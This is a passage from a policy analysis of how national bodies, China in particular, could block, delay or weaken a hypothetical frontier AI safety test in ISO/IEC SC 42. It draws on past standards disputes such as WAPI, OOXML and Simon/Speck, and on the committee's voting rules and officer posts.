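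The European Union is the largest existing bloc on the older list, with 16 countries. If they voted together, they could defeat a proposal in a committee of 41 alone. They often split, but they might not if an SC 42 standard threatened to conflict with the harmonised standards for the AI Act. The United States, like China, has one vote and would need allies.

A frontier safety standard seems more likely to face a mixed group of opponents than a Chinese bloc. China might object that the standard's test ignores its own idea of safety. Some European bodies might prefer a text from their own committee, and countries with large AI companies might think the test too expensive. A poor country might vote no because it couldn't carry out the test. The rules count these votes together even if the countries agree on nothing else. Three or four votes from China and its closest partners could then decide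 the result, despite being a small part of the opposition.

### WAPI: China's own proposal loses

In 2006 China lost the best-known vote of its early years in the international standards system, over WAPI (Wireless Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), a Chinese method of securing wireless networks. WAPI competed with 802.11i, a Wi-Fi security standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in the United States. China had planned to require foreign firms to work with one of 11 Chinese companies in order to use WAPI, but postponed the policy when the US State Department objected, according to Ellinger (2006). SC 6, the JTC 1 committee for telecommunications between systems, also took up the dispute at its meetings in 2004 and 2005.

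JTC 1 then held parallel votes on the two texts under its "fast-track" procedure, which sent a finished document straight to a ballot of all the national bodies. The thresholds were the same as today's for an enquiry draft. CERNET, China's education and research network, reported eight votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i. The ballots were separate, so the 24 weren't necessarily votes against WAPI. But if only those 24 countries had voted on WAPI, it would have needed 16 votes to reach two-thirds.

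The same figures show how close a small group can come to blocking a rival's text. If all eight supporters of WAPI had also voted against 802.11i, exactly a quarter of the 32 votes would have been negative. The draft would still have passed the quarter test, but one more negative vote would have blocked it. No source gives the actual number of votes against 802.11i, which became an international standard that July.

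China's opponents gave mainly procedural and technical reasons rather than geopolitical ones. According to InformationWeek, some national bodies wrote that WAPI came out of a relatively closed process, that its developers had not disclosed some of the underlying technology, including security algorithms, and that it seemed incompatible with 802.11i and its predecessors. Many also hoped to harmonise the two standards, with 802.11i as the basis. It probably helped 802.11i that it was already well established in the market.

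The Chinese side didn't accept that the result was fair. WAPI's promoters accused the American standard's backers of "dirty tricks", according to the Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006). InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports that the Chinese group behind WAPI claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that IEEE had misled the voting bodies. The group blamed Intel's influence in particular. China said it would use WAPI at home whatever ISO decided.

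WAPI came back in 2008. After a meeting in Montreux, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 6 sent its members and IEEE its paper *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) for three months of review ("IS" means International Standard). It also circulated its *WAPI TR Sample Draft* (2008), a 154-page version written as a Technical Report, which would need less support than an International Standard. BSI or SAC could do the same after losing a vote.

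WAPI is weak evidence about China's power to block a standard, because China was mainly trying to pass one. It is better evidence about China's ability to gather votes, which was poor in 2006. China now has far more posts and partners in the system, so it might get more than eight votes today.

### OOXML: the opposition wins, then loses

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format of Microsoft Office. Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted it to JTC 1's fast track when a rival format, OpenDocument, was already an international standard. Critics said that a second standard was unnecessary and that the text, at around 6,000 pages, was too long to review properly.

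In the ballot that closed in September 2007, 17 of the 32 P-members that voted yes or no were in favour (53%), and 18 of all 69 votes were negative (26%). The draft therefore failed both tests. One fewer negative vote would have met the quarter limit, but five more of the 32 P-members would have had to vote yes to reach two-thirds.

Under the fast-track rules of the time, national bodies then met in Geneva in February 2008 to settle the comments submitted with the votes, and had a month afterward to change their positions. Enough of them did so for the standard to pass, with 24 of 32 P-members (75%) in favour and ten of all 71 votes (14%) negative. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success, and ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008.

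China voted no both times. In the final ballot, Brazil, Canada, Cuba, Ecuador, India, Iran, New Zealand, South Africa and Venezuela also voted no. This is the closest thing on record to the coalition that people fear in SC 42, with China, India and several other large developing countries on the same side against an American company. It had ten votes and needed 18 to stop the standard. Among P-members it had eight and needed 11. The opposition had been strong enough in 2007 only because it included countries such as France, Japan and the United Kingdom, most of which could be satisfied with changes to the text.

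The opponents didn't stop the standard, but they delayed it for some months and got changes, including splitting the format into a strict version and a transitional one for older documents.

Several countries upgraded to P-member status shortly before the 2007 vote, and most of them voted for OOXML. Critics accused Microsoft of packing the committee. The most notorious case of recruiting members before a JTC 1 vote was therefore an attempt to pass a standard that would benefit an American company. Opponents of a standard could use the same method with fewer recruits. If 36 members vote at the enquiry stage, nine no votes make up a quarter, and each additional no vote must be matched by three additional yes votes to keep the share from rising.

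OOXML would have a harder time under the 2026 rules. ISO/IEC (2024) still had a fast-track procedure in its separate supplement for JTC 1, but the new edition has an "adoption process" for outside documents instead. It begins with a four-week ballot in which two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree to start. The document then goes to an enquiry vote. If it fails, the adoption ends, and the text can continue through ordinary development only if the submitter chose that option at the outset. The submitter also can't make urgent technical changes and keep the fast route. After a vote like that of September 2007, the text would now go back to the working group or be dropped.

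A government institute or an industry group might save time by writing a good frontier safety test outside SC 42 and then asking the committee to adopt it as an International Standard. A third of the voting P-members could reject it in an initial ballot within four weeks, before anyone had discussed the comments in a meeting. Adoption as a Publicly Available Specification has no such initial ballot.

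### Simon and Speck: a minority stops the US government

Simon and Speck are families of ciphers, or encryption methods, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed for devices with little computing power. In 2014 the US national body proposed them for a lightweight encryption standard under SC 27, JTC 1's information security committee. SC 27 dropped them in April 2018.

NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* says that a solid majority of the participating national bodies voted in favour at each of three ballot stages, but that the proposal didn't get the "effective 75%" it needed. NSA doesn't publish the counts. If its account is right, support was between half and three-quarters. The 75% matches the rule that no more than a quarter of votes may be negative, but that rule formally applies at the enquiry ballot, which the text never reached. At the committee stage, the fallback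 when consensus was in doubt was a two-thirds majority.

The opposition was about trust as much as mathematics. The NSA had earlier got a random-number generator, Dual EC, into an ISO standard, and it turned out to contain a back door. Ashur and Luykx, cryptographers from KU Leuven in Belgium and critics of the new proposal, write in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that the proposal met significant opposition at every meeting for three and a half years. In the first consultation, Germany and Norway objected to it, while the United States and Russia supported it.

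The American side conceded gradually. Many of the original variants used small blocks of data, which critics thought unsafe. In April 2016 the proposers were still defending a block size of 48 bits. By October they had removed it, and by April 2017 everything below 128 bits. This defeated part of the proposal's purpose, since the ciphers were meant for very small devices. The committee rejected the reduced proposal as well. Its working group concluded that the algorithms were "not properly motivated" and that experts didn't understand their security well enough. It added that this was no judgement on their quality.

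NSA cites more than 70 security papers by outside cryptographers that it says support its conclusion. Critics complained that NSA would not release its internal analysis, which left outsiders to look for flaws themselves. Ashur and Luykx also say the process put the burden of proof on the dissenters, which they thought wrong for a security standard.

Their account describes how a blocking minority forms. National bodies that lack expertise in a subject tend to approve a text by default, so the opponents had to ask each country individually whether it was really happy with the ciphers. Only about ten countries were regularly active in the subject. The arithmetic above is therefore too simple, because it assumes that every vote is available to either side. An opponent of BSI's test would start with many countries approving it by default, and would have to give each of them a reason to change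 its vote.

The critics succeeded because they had a technical case that other experts could check. China could do the same if BSI's test had similar weaknesses, and it might well have them. A government that offers a test of whether a model can attack computer networks may refuse to publish the tasks, fearing that they would help attackers or that developers would train models on them. Other countries would then have to trust a test they couldn't examine, as they had to trust NSA's analysis. A Chinese objection on those grounds would be reasonable and would probably win support from Germany and Norway.

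This is the only case here in which a minority blocked a great power's proposal outright, after first diluting and delaying it. The minority did not need a rival state's backing, and the great power lost despite having more votes.

### IEEE 802: China votes no and loses

IEEE's 802 committee, which writes the standards behind Wi-Fi and Ethernet, submits the finished texts to SC 6 so that ISO and IEC can also issue them as international standards. China has repeatedly voted against these texts, largely because of security disagreements that date back to WAPI.

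The 2022 vote was on the final draft of the 2020 edition of the main Wi-Fi standard. Stanley's *IEEE 802/802.11 Working Group Response* (2022), a letter from the chair of IEEE's Wi-Fi working group to the secretary of SC 6, gave the group's approved answers to comments from the ballot. The letter covered comments from only one national body, China's. ISO and IEC published the standard that year.

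The letter gives no tally. A single negative vote exceeds a quarter of the total only if fewer than four countries vote, so China can't block IEEE standards if it is the only country voting against them. It can't change them at the final-draft stage either, because ISO and IEC save comments made then for the next revision.

IEEE's engineers have to write answers to the objections, and their group then has to approve them. IEEE 802 also has a standing committee for its relations with SC 6, whose chair received a copy of the letter. This is a modest burden for a large organisation with a mature text. Wi-Fi was already in use all over the world, so it mattered little when ISO published its version. A frontier safety standard would not have an established market like that, so a delay at the last ballot would matter more.

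China has acted here more like a persistent objector than a coalition builder. For years it has submitted comments registering its disagreement, but it apparently hasn't persuaded enough others to join it. This seems consistent with Sheehan and Feldgoise's work. China might also not be trying hard to persuade other members, since it can use its own security methods at home regardless of what ISO publishes.

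### No failed ballot in SC 42's public record

No SC 42 proposal or draft is publicly known to have failed its ballot. This is limited evidence that members agree, because SC 42 doesn't routinely publish its vote counts. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists 21 ballots on new work that SC 42's plenaries agreed to launch between October 2019 and April 2023, but it doesn't give the results.

Many of them can be traced. The April 2020 plenary agreed to launch six ballots, on three parts of a data-quality series, the life cycle of AI systems, guidelines for applications, and an architecture for knowledge engineering. By October the committee had approved project plans for all six, so all six must have passed. At least a dozen of the 21 have since been published, including documents on the controllability of AI systems and on requirements for auditors. The 2023 batch dealt more with safety, with proposals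 on human oversight and on functional safety requirements.

None of this shows how China voted or by what margin the proposals passed. Outsiders can't tell a proposal that got 34 of 36 votes from one that got 24. The difficult cases also probably never reached a ballot. The committee discusses most proposals at a plenary first, and a sponsor who hears 15 delegations complain there will usually withdraw, narrow the scope or ask for a preliminary work item. A skilled opponent can therefore succeed without winning a vote, and there will be no record of a failed ballot.

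## How a text can be weakened before the vote

Members vote on a text that is almost finished. By the time BSI's hypothetical network-intrusion test reached its enquiry ballot, experts would have spent many months arguing over what it covered and how much it required. A country could then only vote yes or no and attach comments. An opponent with too few votes to defeat the test would do better to weaken it while the experts were still writing it. But other members could notice and object, and nobody could stop the work merely by refusing to agree.

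### The proposal sets the limits

BSI would settle much of the content in its proposal form, which states the scope, the type of document, the working group that should write it and BSI's nominee for project leader. ISO/IEC also suggest that proposers say whether they want requirements that an auditor can check or only guidance, and whether they expect regulators to refer to the document. If BSI asked for only guidance to win votes, it would weaken its own test before anyone else had changed it.

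BSI has to discuss the proposal with SC 42's chair and secretariat before submitting it, and their review should take no more than two weeks. Headquarters can send back a proposal for a new committee for more work, but the rules for a new standard include no such power. The chair and secretariat could therefore discourage BSI but apparently not refuse its proposal.

Members start bargaining before the formal ballot. Typically a working group recommends a project and a plenary agrees to launch the vote. The Versailles plenary in October 2024 agreed to six such ballots, five of which drew at least one objection. The United Kingdom and the United States each objected to four. Both opposed a framework for describing machine learning models, for which the nominated editor was Chinese, but their other objections were to projects with Indian or Korean nominees. None of these objections kept a proposal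 from going to a ballot. The committee's resolutions record no objection or abstention by China on any subject. One meeting is a small sample, though, and resolutions don't show what delegates conceded in conversation.

Once members have approved a project, its scope is easier to narrow than to expand. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must confirm an expansion or a significant technical change. The rule doesn't mention narrowing. Unless it also amounted to a significant technical change, narrowing would presumably need only a simple majority, the default for committee decisions. If 36 members voted, 24 would have to agree to extend BSI's test from network intrusion to biological weapons, while 19 might be enough to limit it to models sold as security products.

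SC 42 routinely rewords the scopes of its documents. In Versailles it approved a "clarification" of the scope of its guidance on lightweight AI systems, and the approved wording excludes methods for training models more efficiently. Canada and Germany abstained. Members can have ordinary reasons for such a change, so a politically motivated one would be hard to spot.

### What the officers can do

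A working group has to reach consensus on a draft before the draft can go to the committee, so a majority alone does not settle a disagreement. Four officers have some influence over how the discussion ends.

| Officer | How the person gets the post | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of SC 42 | ANSI nominates, and two-thirds of JTC 1's members voting must approve | Judges whether a draft has consensus, may skip the committee draft, and chooses the next step after an enquiry vote | Has no vote and can't be a national delegate |
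| Convenor | SC 42 appoints for up to three years, and may reappoint without limit | Runs the working group and reports its recommendations | Needs the group's consensus, and SC 42 can choose someone else |
| Project leader | SC 42 appoints, taking account of the proposer's nominee | Manages one project and normally leads the group's discussion of it | Answers to the convenor |
| Project editor | SC 42 may appoint a member of the group | Updates and edits the text | Must follow the group's instructions |

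All four must act in what ISO/IEC call a "purely international capacity", which means setting aside their country's position. ANSI has the same duty as secretariat. A breach would be hard to prove, because an officer who favours a weak test for national reasons can nearly always give a technical reason. The practical safeguard is that SC 42 appoints the people who run its groups and projects and can replace them. A convenor's national body has to confirm the appointment but can't later replace the convenor on its own, so neither Beijing nor Washington could replace one who had become too independent.

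When a convenor's term ends, the committee manager must keep the call for candidates open for at least six weeks. If there are several candidates, members vote and the one with the most votes wins, even without a majority. A country with a loyal minority of supporters could win a post if its rivals split the remaining votes.

Officers' influence is probably greatest over small decisions. The convenor calls the meetings, and the project leader steers the discussion of the text. If the experts agree that a sentence is too strict, the editor may have to write the milder wording, and tired experts may not reopen the point at the next meeting. Any expert can object to the new wording if they notice it.

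One person may also hold several posts. In Versailles, SC 42 reappointed Adam Leon Smith, a British expert, as editor of two documents and approved him as convenor of the joint working group on software testing until the end of 2027. BSI's test might well go to that group. Chinese experts could then reasonably ask whether a British convenor was impartial about a British proposal, just as British experts might question a Chinese convenor handling a Chinese proposal.

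### Many experts, one vote

SC 42 has more than 800 experts, an average of about 16 for each participating member, though they are surely spread unevenly. A country that sends 40 still has one vote, but during drafting it can cover every subgroup, comment on every clause and have someone in every online meeting, whatever the hour. A country with one expert has to choose which work to follow, and may first see a changed requirement when the committee draft arrives.

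ISO/IEC recommend keeping working groups reasonably small, and SC 42 may set a maximum number of experts for each P-member and liaison organisation. A cap would stop any country from dominating a working group by numbers, but it would also limit the United States and the United Kingdom, whose governments and laboratories have much of the expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities. BSI would lose more than it gained from a cap that kept out ten Chinese generalists if it also kept out the British and American specialists who designed the tests.

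Other rules make it harder to pack a meeting at short notice. Only registered experts may take part, and a convenor may invite a guest to no more than two meetings. Contributions are due three weeks before a working group meets face to face, and the group can consider a late document only if all the experts present agree. A single expert can therefore block discussion of a text that arrived the night before.

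What happens between meetings is harder to regulate. A well-staffed country can arrive with finished text, and the other experts must then accept it or write something better.

### Automated vehicles: a Chinese-led group

The best-documented example of this kind of preparation comes from ISO's committee on road vehicles. In early 2018, Chinese representatives proposed a working group on test scenarios for automated driving, and ISO approved it that April under a Chinese convenor. It was the first ISO group on car standards that China had convened. The group was to classify the situations a self-driving car might meet, especially those that lead to accidents, so that others could build a database of test scenarios.

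MacroPolo's *Standards Bearer?* (2021) used public documents and Chinese press coverage to reconstruct how China supported the working group. The convenor, Wang Zhao, came from CATARC, a state-run automotive research institute. CATARC also set up an "expert support group" in China that included its own staff, academics, and engineers from companies such as Huawei and the carmaker SAIC. Wang assigned the support group to help China run the working group, draft proposals for Chinese representatives to submit, and help turn the resulting ISO standards into Chinese ones.

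Wang's colleague Sun Hang led the first project, a glossary. In April, Wang asked the working group to prepare a committee draft. In July, more than 70 people attended a meeting of the support group and reviewed every proposal under consideration and the remaining problems. The working group finished the draft that autumn and submitted it for a vote in January 2021. The rules don't forbid such help, and BSI could ask a British government laboratory for the same.

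A Chinese expert led one of the group's four projects, and experts from Japan, the United Kingdom and Germany led the others. The only other project due to have a Chinese leader was judged too immature and did not go ahead, even though the convenor was Chinese. China had no rival domestic text to promote and planned to adopt whatever ISO produced. MacroPolo concluded that China did not appear to be abusing its position.

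This is useful evidence that a Chinese convenor doesn't give China control of a group. It is less useful for judging whether China would weaken a standard it disliked, because here China wanted the standards to exist. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the study, later co-wrote the case against alarm with Feldgoise, so the two works partly reflect one researcher's judgement. He couldn't compare the glossary with the support group's version because the working group's documents were not public. His account stops in mid-2021.

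Sheehan suggested that the calm might be because the industry was immature, with few profits yet at stake. The abuses he knew of were mostly in commercially or politically important technologies such as 5G. The science of testing for dangerous capabilities is immature, but the tests could delay the release of very valuable products, and governments already care about them. A group writing BSI's test would probably be less harmonious than the one on automated driving.

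### When the chair may declare agreement

After the committee draft has gone out for comment, the chair decides whether members agree. The formal test is "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues", so the chair must judge whether opposition is sustained and whether the issues are substantial.

After the comment period, the secretariat has four weeks to compile the replies. With the chair and project leader, it then proposes discussing the draft at a meeting, circulating a revised draft, or going ahead to the enquiry ballot. If two or more P-members disagree with either of the last two options, the members must discuss the text at a meeting. If they can't agree there, another draft must follow within 12 weeks. China would therefore need only one partner to force a meeting, but at least nine to defeat a finished draft if 36 countries voted.

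Suppose SAC objects that BSI's test would teach attackers how to break into networks, and repeats the objection at every meeting. Only objections made in minuted meetings count. The chair and secretariat must then decide whether SAC represents an important part of the interests concerned. If SAC doesn't, they record the objection and carry on. If it does, they must try to resolve the objection, but they may send the text to the ballot even if they fail. They may also refuse a concession that would lose everyone else's agreement.

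ISO/IEC don't say how many countries make up an "important part", and leave the committee's leaders to decide case by case. This could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because China, though only one country out of 49, is among the few with companies that build the most capable models. An American chair would find it awkward to rule that Chinese developers were a minor interest in a standard about their products. An objection from the United States would be equally hard to dismiss.

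Because the committee's leaders must seek a compromise, SAC can use an objection to bargain for milder wording, which they may grant to save time or to keep China involved. If they are unsure whether members agree on a revised draft, they can decide by a two-thirds vote. SAC would then need allies again, because its objection would give it a hearing and some delay but no right to block the text.

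### Choosing the next chair

Someone new will soon make these judgements, because Wael William Diab's term as chair ends in December 2027. An older copy of ISO's committee page listed his term as ending at the end of 2024, so he has since received a three-year extension, the longest the current rules allow. ISO/IEC JTC 1 appointed him when it created the committee in 2017, so the nine-year limit presumably runs from a later formal start.

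Twelve months before the term ends, headquarters must ask ANSI whether it has a candidate. If ANSI has none, it may issue a 12-week call for nominations. ISO/IEC encourage secretariats to consider someone from another country, but ANSI could nominate another American.

China can't nominate a chair unless ANSI opens the call, and it would struggle to block ANSI's choice. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members at its plenary in São Paulo in May. If all 25 voted, nine would have to oppose the candidate to prevent a two-thirds majority. China, Brazil, India, Nigeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Africa would have eight votes together, and the other seven are unlikely to all vote with China.

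A successor may serve as chair-elect for up to a year before taking over. At the same plenary, JTC 1 appointed chairs-elect for two other subcommittees whose new chairs start in 2027, and it had chosen its own next chair, Laura Lindsay, six months earlier (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). Another subcommittee, SC 2, agreed to send JTC 1 a succession plan for its November 2026 plenary. If SC 42 follows a similar timetable, its next chair could be known by mid-2027.

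The convenors of the groups on foundations, trustworthiness, applications and software testing also have terms ending in 2027, although SC 42 can reappoint them. A safety standard proposed this winter would probably still be in development then, so its supporters should not count on the present officers staying until it is finished.

### Ways to weaken BSI's test

An opponent could greatly weaken the test without removing the subject from the committee's programme. The wording in the table is invented.

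| Change | Strong version | Weak version | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | All general-purpose models, before release | Models sold as security products | Probably a simple majority of SC 42, or two-thirds for a significant technical change |
| "Should" in place of "shall" | The developer shall run the test before each release | The developer should consider running the test | Consensus among the experts, then in the committee |
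| Technical Report in place of a standard | An International Standard with requirements | A survey of methods for testing intrusion skills | A simple majority of SC 42 to start the report |
| Removed test values | A model that completes five of the 50 tasks fails | The developer shall set and record its own limit | Consensus among the experts, then in the committee |

Removing the test values may do the most harm while drawing the least objection. The text still uses the word "shall", and an auditor can still issue a certificate. But the auditor now checks only that the developer has written down a limit, and a developer could set one that its model was sure to pass. Two certified companies might therefore have accepted very different levels of danger.

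Each of these changes can also be the right decision. Models improve so fast that a fixed limit of five tasks might mean little by publication. A report could be the honest choice if laboratories can't yet reproduce one another's results, and a test that works only for security products shouldn't be presented as covering every model. If Chinese experts wanted to weaken the test for political reasons, they could wait for someone else to propose the change and then agree.

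Once the weak wording is in the draft, supporters of the strong wording have to win the argument for changing it, and they might not get much help. Ashur and Luykx found that countries without expertise in encryption tended to approve whatever text they were given. The same habit would help keep a weakened safety test in the draft.

The supporters could threaten to vote against a text that was too weak, but if they carried out the threat they might get no standard at all. An opponent who would be happy with no standard has much less to fear from a failed ballot. BSI would therefore be under more pressure to compromise than SAC, unless it could publish the strong version elsewhere. Even concessions may not be enough, as the Americans found with Simon and Speck.

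### Getting a requirement back

A national body that wants a requirement restored can ask for it in its comments on the committee draft. If the secretariat plans to circulate a revised draft or move on to the enquiry ballot, it must show members what action it took on each comment. So BSI could find out which comment had led to the removal of its limit, ask for a technical justification, and look for one other member to help it force a meeting. These rules help members who want a stronger text as much as those who want a weaker one.

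If the people running the project were the problem, SC 42 could appoint a different project leader. JTC 1 could also move the secretariat to another country by majority vote if ANSI persistently failed in its duties, but a single weakened draft is unlikely to lead to that.

BSI could also appeal to JTC 1 within eight weeks of an SC 42 decision. If JTC 1 backed its subcommittee, BSI could go to the technical management board and then to the council board, whose decision is final. A P-member may argue that a committee broke the rules, or that its action or inaction was against the interests of trade or of public concerns such as safety. Experts can't appeal on their own, so a British expert who lost the argument in the working group would first have to persuade BSI to appeal.

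BSI could try to appeal on safety grounds, but an appeal over a proposal or a draft is admissible only if it also raises a question of principle or the content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. A complaint that five tasks had become "a limit set by the developer" would probably look like an ordinary technical disagreement. BSI would have a better chance if the chair had declared consensus without trying to resolve a sustained objection.

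Opponents of a standard can also appeal, but this gives them little power to obstruct it. Work continues up to and including the final ballot while an appeal is pending, so an appeal can at most delay publication. The appeals against OOXML, for example, did not stop its publication.

### What outsiders can see

Members can trace a change to the comment that caused it, but the public usually can't. ISO/IEC bar journalists from all meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on the discussions or other people's positions and contributions. Only the meeting's leaders may speak publicly about the consensus reached, and only as part of an official press event. The committee manager may record a meeting if nobody objects, but must keep the recording confidential and destroy it once the minutes are approved. ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login.

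Some of this privacy is justified. Experts can change their minds more easily when nobody will quote their first position in a newspaper, and an engineer may speak more freely against an employer's or a government's preference. But privacy also protects a country that argues for safety in public and against a safety requirement in the meeting. If BSI's test were published without its limit, a British expert couldn't tell a reporter that the Chinese, or the Americans, had asked for the change.

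Resolutions sometimes become public, as the ones from Versailles did, and they name the countries that objected. They don't include the comments on drafts, where most of the weakening would happen. Outsiders can compare a published standard with an earlier draft if one has leaked or a national body has released one for public comment, but will see only that the wording changed.

Much of what is known about disputes in other committees comes from participants. Ashur and Luykx, for instance, named the countries that objected to Simon and Speck. A similar account of SC 42 would seem to break the current rule. But the rule lets participants describe their own contributions, so SAC or BSI could publish its own comments on a safety standard if it wanted credit for them.

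## How much of the committee's work China leads

China leads roughly a tenth of SC 42's work. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six of the committee's published documents and were leading five more, out of about 100 published or in development. Americans, Irish and Japanese hold more of the committee's posts than Chinese experts do, and Germans, Britons and Japanese have done more of the editing. SAMR, China's market regulator, claims 78 international AI standards, but most of those seem to belong to other committees.

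### How China prepares its positions

SAC casts China's vote in SC 42, and CESI does much of the preparation as secretariat of the mirror committee, SAC/TC28/SC42. English-language accounts often call the mirror committee "SC42" too, so readers can easily confuse its figures with those of the international committee. For example, SESEC counted more than 600 people at the mirror committee's standards week in Beijing in July 2025, but they were mostly there to discuss China's own standards.

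The mirror committee belongs to TC28, China's national committee for information technology. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* reports that SAMR approved 114 members for TC28's latest term. TC28 follows all of JTC 1 except SC 27, on information security, and SC 32, according to SESEC (2025). The mirror committee would prepare China's position on BSI's hypothetical network-intrusion test, but many of the country's network security specialists presumably work through TC260, the cybersecurity committee. CESI runs the secretariats of both committees, so it could settle most disagreements before SAC voted.

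In July 2025 China's mirror committee had 62 expert members, 602 member companies and 27 working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). Most of the working groups formed in 2024 deal with applications in particular industries. An older group, which handles international work, has adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology and management systems for use in China. It plans to submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones, and take leading roles in governance, trustworthiness and data. Trustworthiness covers risk, so the group wants more influence over the subjects closest to a frontier safety standard.

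The clearest example of China's preparation is a CESI symposium held in Beijing on 8 April 2026, 12 days before SC 42's Singapore plenary opened. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi, iFlytek, SenseTime, Hisense, ZTE, Ant Group and Sangfor among the companies present. Officials came from SAMR, the industry ministry and the commerce ministry. CESI presented China's overall strategy. Huawei then briefed the officials and other companies on SC 42, the state research academy CAICT reported on the ITU, and Alibaba discussed the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols.

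Universities attend the standards weeks too, though companies and institutes seem to do more of the drafting. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, leads some of the mirror committee's drafts on chips and computing, as do chip makers such as Enflame and Birentech. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud lead a national standard that grades how well companies use AI.

Other countries also prepare positions at home. In 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national body, set its experts a deadline 17 days before one SC 42 ballot closed, presumably to leave time to agree on a reply. China differs in scale and in how closely its ministries are involved.

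Members of the Chinese committee sometimes disagree with each other, too. At a workshop in April 2026, experts reviewed a draft on a common way to program AI chips from different makers. According to SESEC, it received "overwhelmingly negative feedback" because many major chip producers couldn't meet its requirements. Chinese companies can evidently oppose a draft that would cost them money, even when it is an officially supported national project.

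### What observers expected in 2018

DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, saw SC 42's first meeting, held in Beijing in 2018, as part of a plan. In January that year, CESI had organised more than two dozen companies, associations and academic organisations to write a white paper that described AI standards as crucial to "seizing a new round of technology dominance".

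DigiChina found several motives. Shared standards would help Chinese companies pool data and connect their systems. Companies can also collect royalties when a standard requires technology they have patented, as in 5G. Good tests for products such as service robots might prevent accidents that would turn the public against AI. Officials also felt that China had been absent when others wrote the rules of the internet, and didn't want that to happen again. An official Chinese account of the Beijing meeting presented standards as a way for China to take a leading role in international governance of AI safety and ethics.

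DigiChina worried that China would succeed, and that government-run technical organisations would gain influence at the expense of the independent groups that inform the debate in North America and Europe. This differs from a fear that China would obstruct standards, because a government that wants to lead on safety and ethics needs international standards on them, even if it wants those standards to include unusual things.

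China started with a strong position in SC 42. Tangli Liu, a Chinese expert, convened one of the three study groups that preceded the working groups, and its secretary was also Chinese. Liu then became the first convenor of WG 5, on computational methods, and her Chinese successor, Ning Sun, still runs it. WG 4, on use cases and applications, also had a Chinese secretary, but a Japanese one has since taken over.

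### Posts and experts

The latest full list of officers is in the business plan that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 sent to its parent committee in September 2025. The list has 19 posts, counting the chair, the committee manager, convenors and secretaries. The United States and Ireland have four each, Japan has three and the United Kingdom has two. China has one, as do Italy, France, Switzerland, Australia and South Africa. Germany and South Korea have none.

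SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from December, says that Chinese experts convene both WG 2, on data, and WG 5, and also provide WG 5's secretary. The September list, however, gives an American, David Boyd, as WG 2's convenor and doesn't mention a secretary for WG 5. A Chinese expert may have replaced Boyd that autumn, since he seems to have taken over around April 2023 and his term was probably nearing its end. If SESEC is right, China has three posts, the same as Japan. Either way, China doesn't convene the groups on foundations, trustworthiness or software testing, which would be the most likely places for BSI's test.

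These lists show an officer's national body but not their employer. A multinational company can have staff in several national committees, so a Huawei engineer who joined through Germany's national body would count as German. An officer's national body is therefore an imperfect guide to the commercial interests involved, whether the company is American or Chinese.

China is stronger in its number of experts. It had 106 registered in SC 42 in July 2025, 23 of whom the mirror committee had recruited in 2024. They take part in all five of SC 42's own working groups, six joint ones and two temporary groups. China supplies up to 13% of SC 42's experts, over six times the average for a participating member. SC 42's business plan doesn't break the total down by country, so the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan or South Korea could have more. Registration is also weak evidence of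 who attends meetings and writes text.

SC 42 also does not publish the size of each country's delegation to its plenaries. The 29 Chinese delegates in Chengdu were at a meeting of the parent committee, JTC 1, which more than 100 people attended, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. China hosted that meeting, and hosts usually send large delegations. China also has a stronger position in JTC 1 than in SC 42. A Chinese expert chairs SC 43, the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, and another convenes the working group on smart cities. China helped to set the agenda in these newer subjects, though even in Chengdu the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of SC 43's work.

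### Editors and new projects

Editors are a better measure of who writes the documents. At its Versailles plenary in October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reappointed editors to 27 positions. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each. China had two, as did the United States, India and Canada.

SC 42's resolutions name the editor it supports for each new project. The Versailles plenary and the one before it in Seoul, recorded in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), together named 20 nominees for 19 projects. India had five, though two of its subjects came up at both meetings, and South Korea had four. China had two, one of whom was nominated jointly with an American.

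The table compares China with the five countries that matter most here. The last column counts the objections each country asked to have recorded in the 68 resolutions from the two plenaries.

| Country | Posts, September 2025 (of 19) | Editors reappointed, October 2024 (of 27) | Nominees for new projects, 2024 (of 20) | Objections, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| United States | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
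| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The counts are rough. The list of reappointments leaves out editors whom SC 42 first appointed that year. China also had a third new project in 2024, the guidance on generative AI risks, which members considered in a ballot between the two meetings. Counting it would bring China close to South Korea but still leave it behind India.

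Which standards a country leads matters more than how many. A German expert, Wei Wei, edits the committee's standard on AI terminology, and another, Peter Deussen, edited its guidance on risk management and then its standard on impact assessment. Germans also edited the requirements for auditors. Germany has therefore been in a better position than China to define "risk" or "safety" for the rest of the world. In October 2025, China's SAC published a national standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks, and it draws on the risk guidance that Deussen edited.

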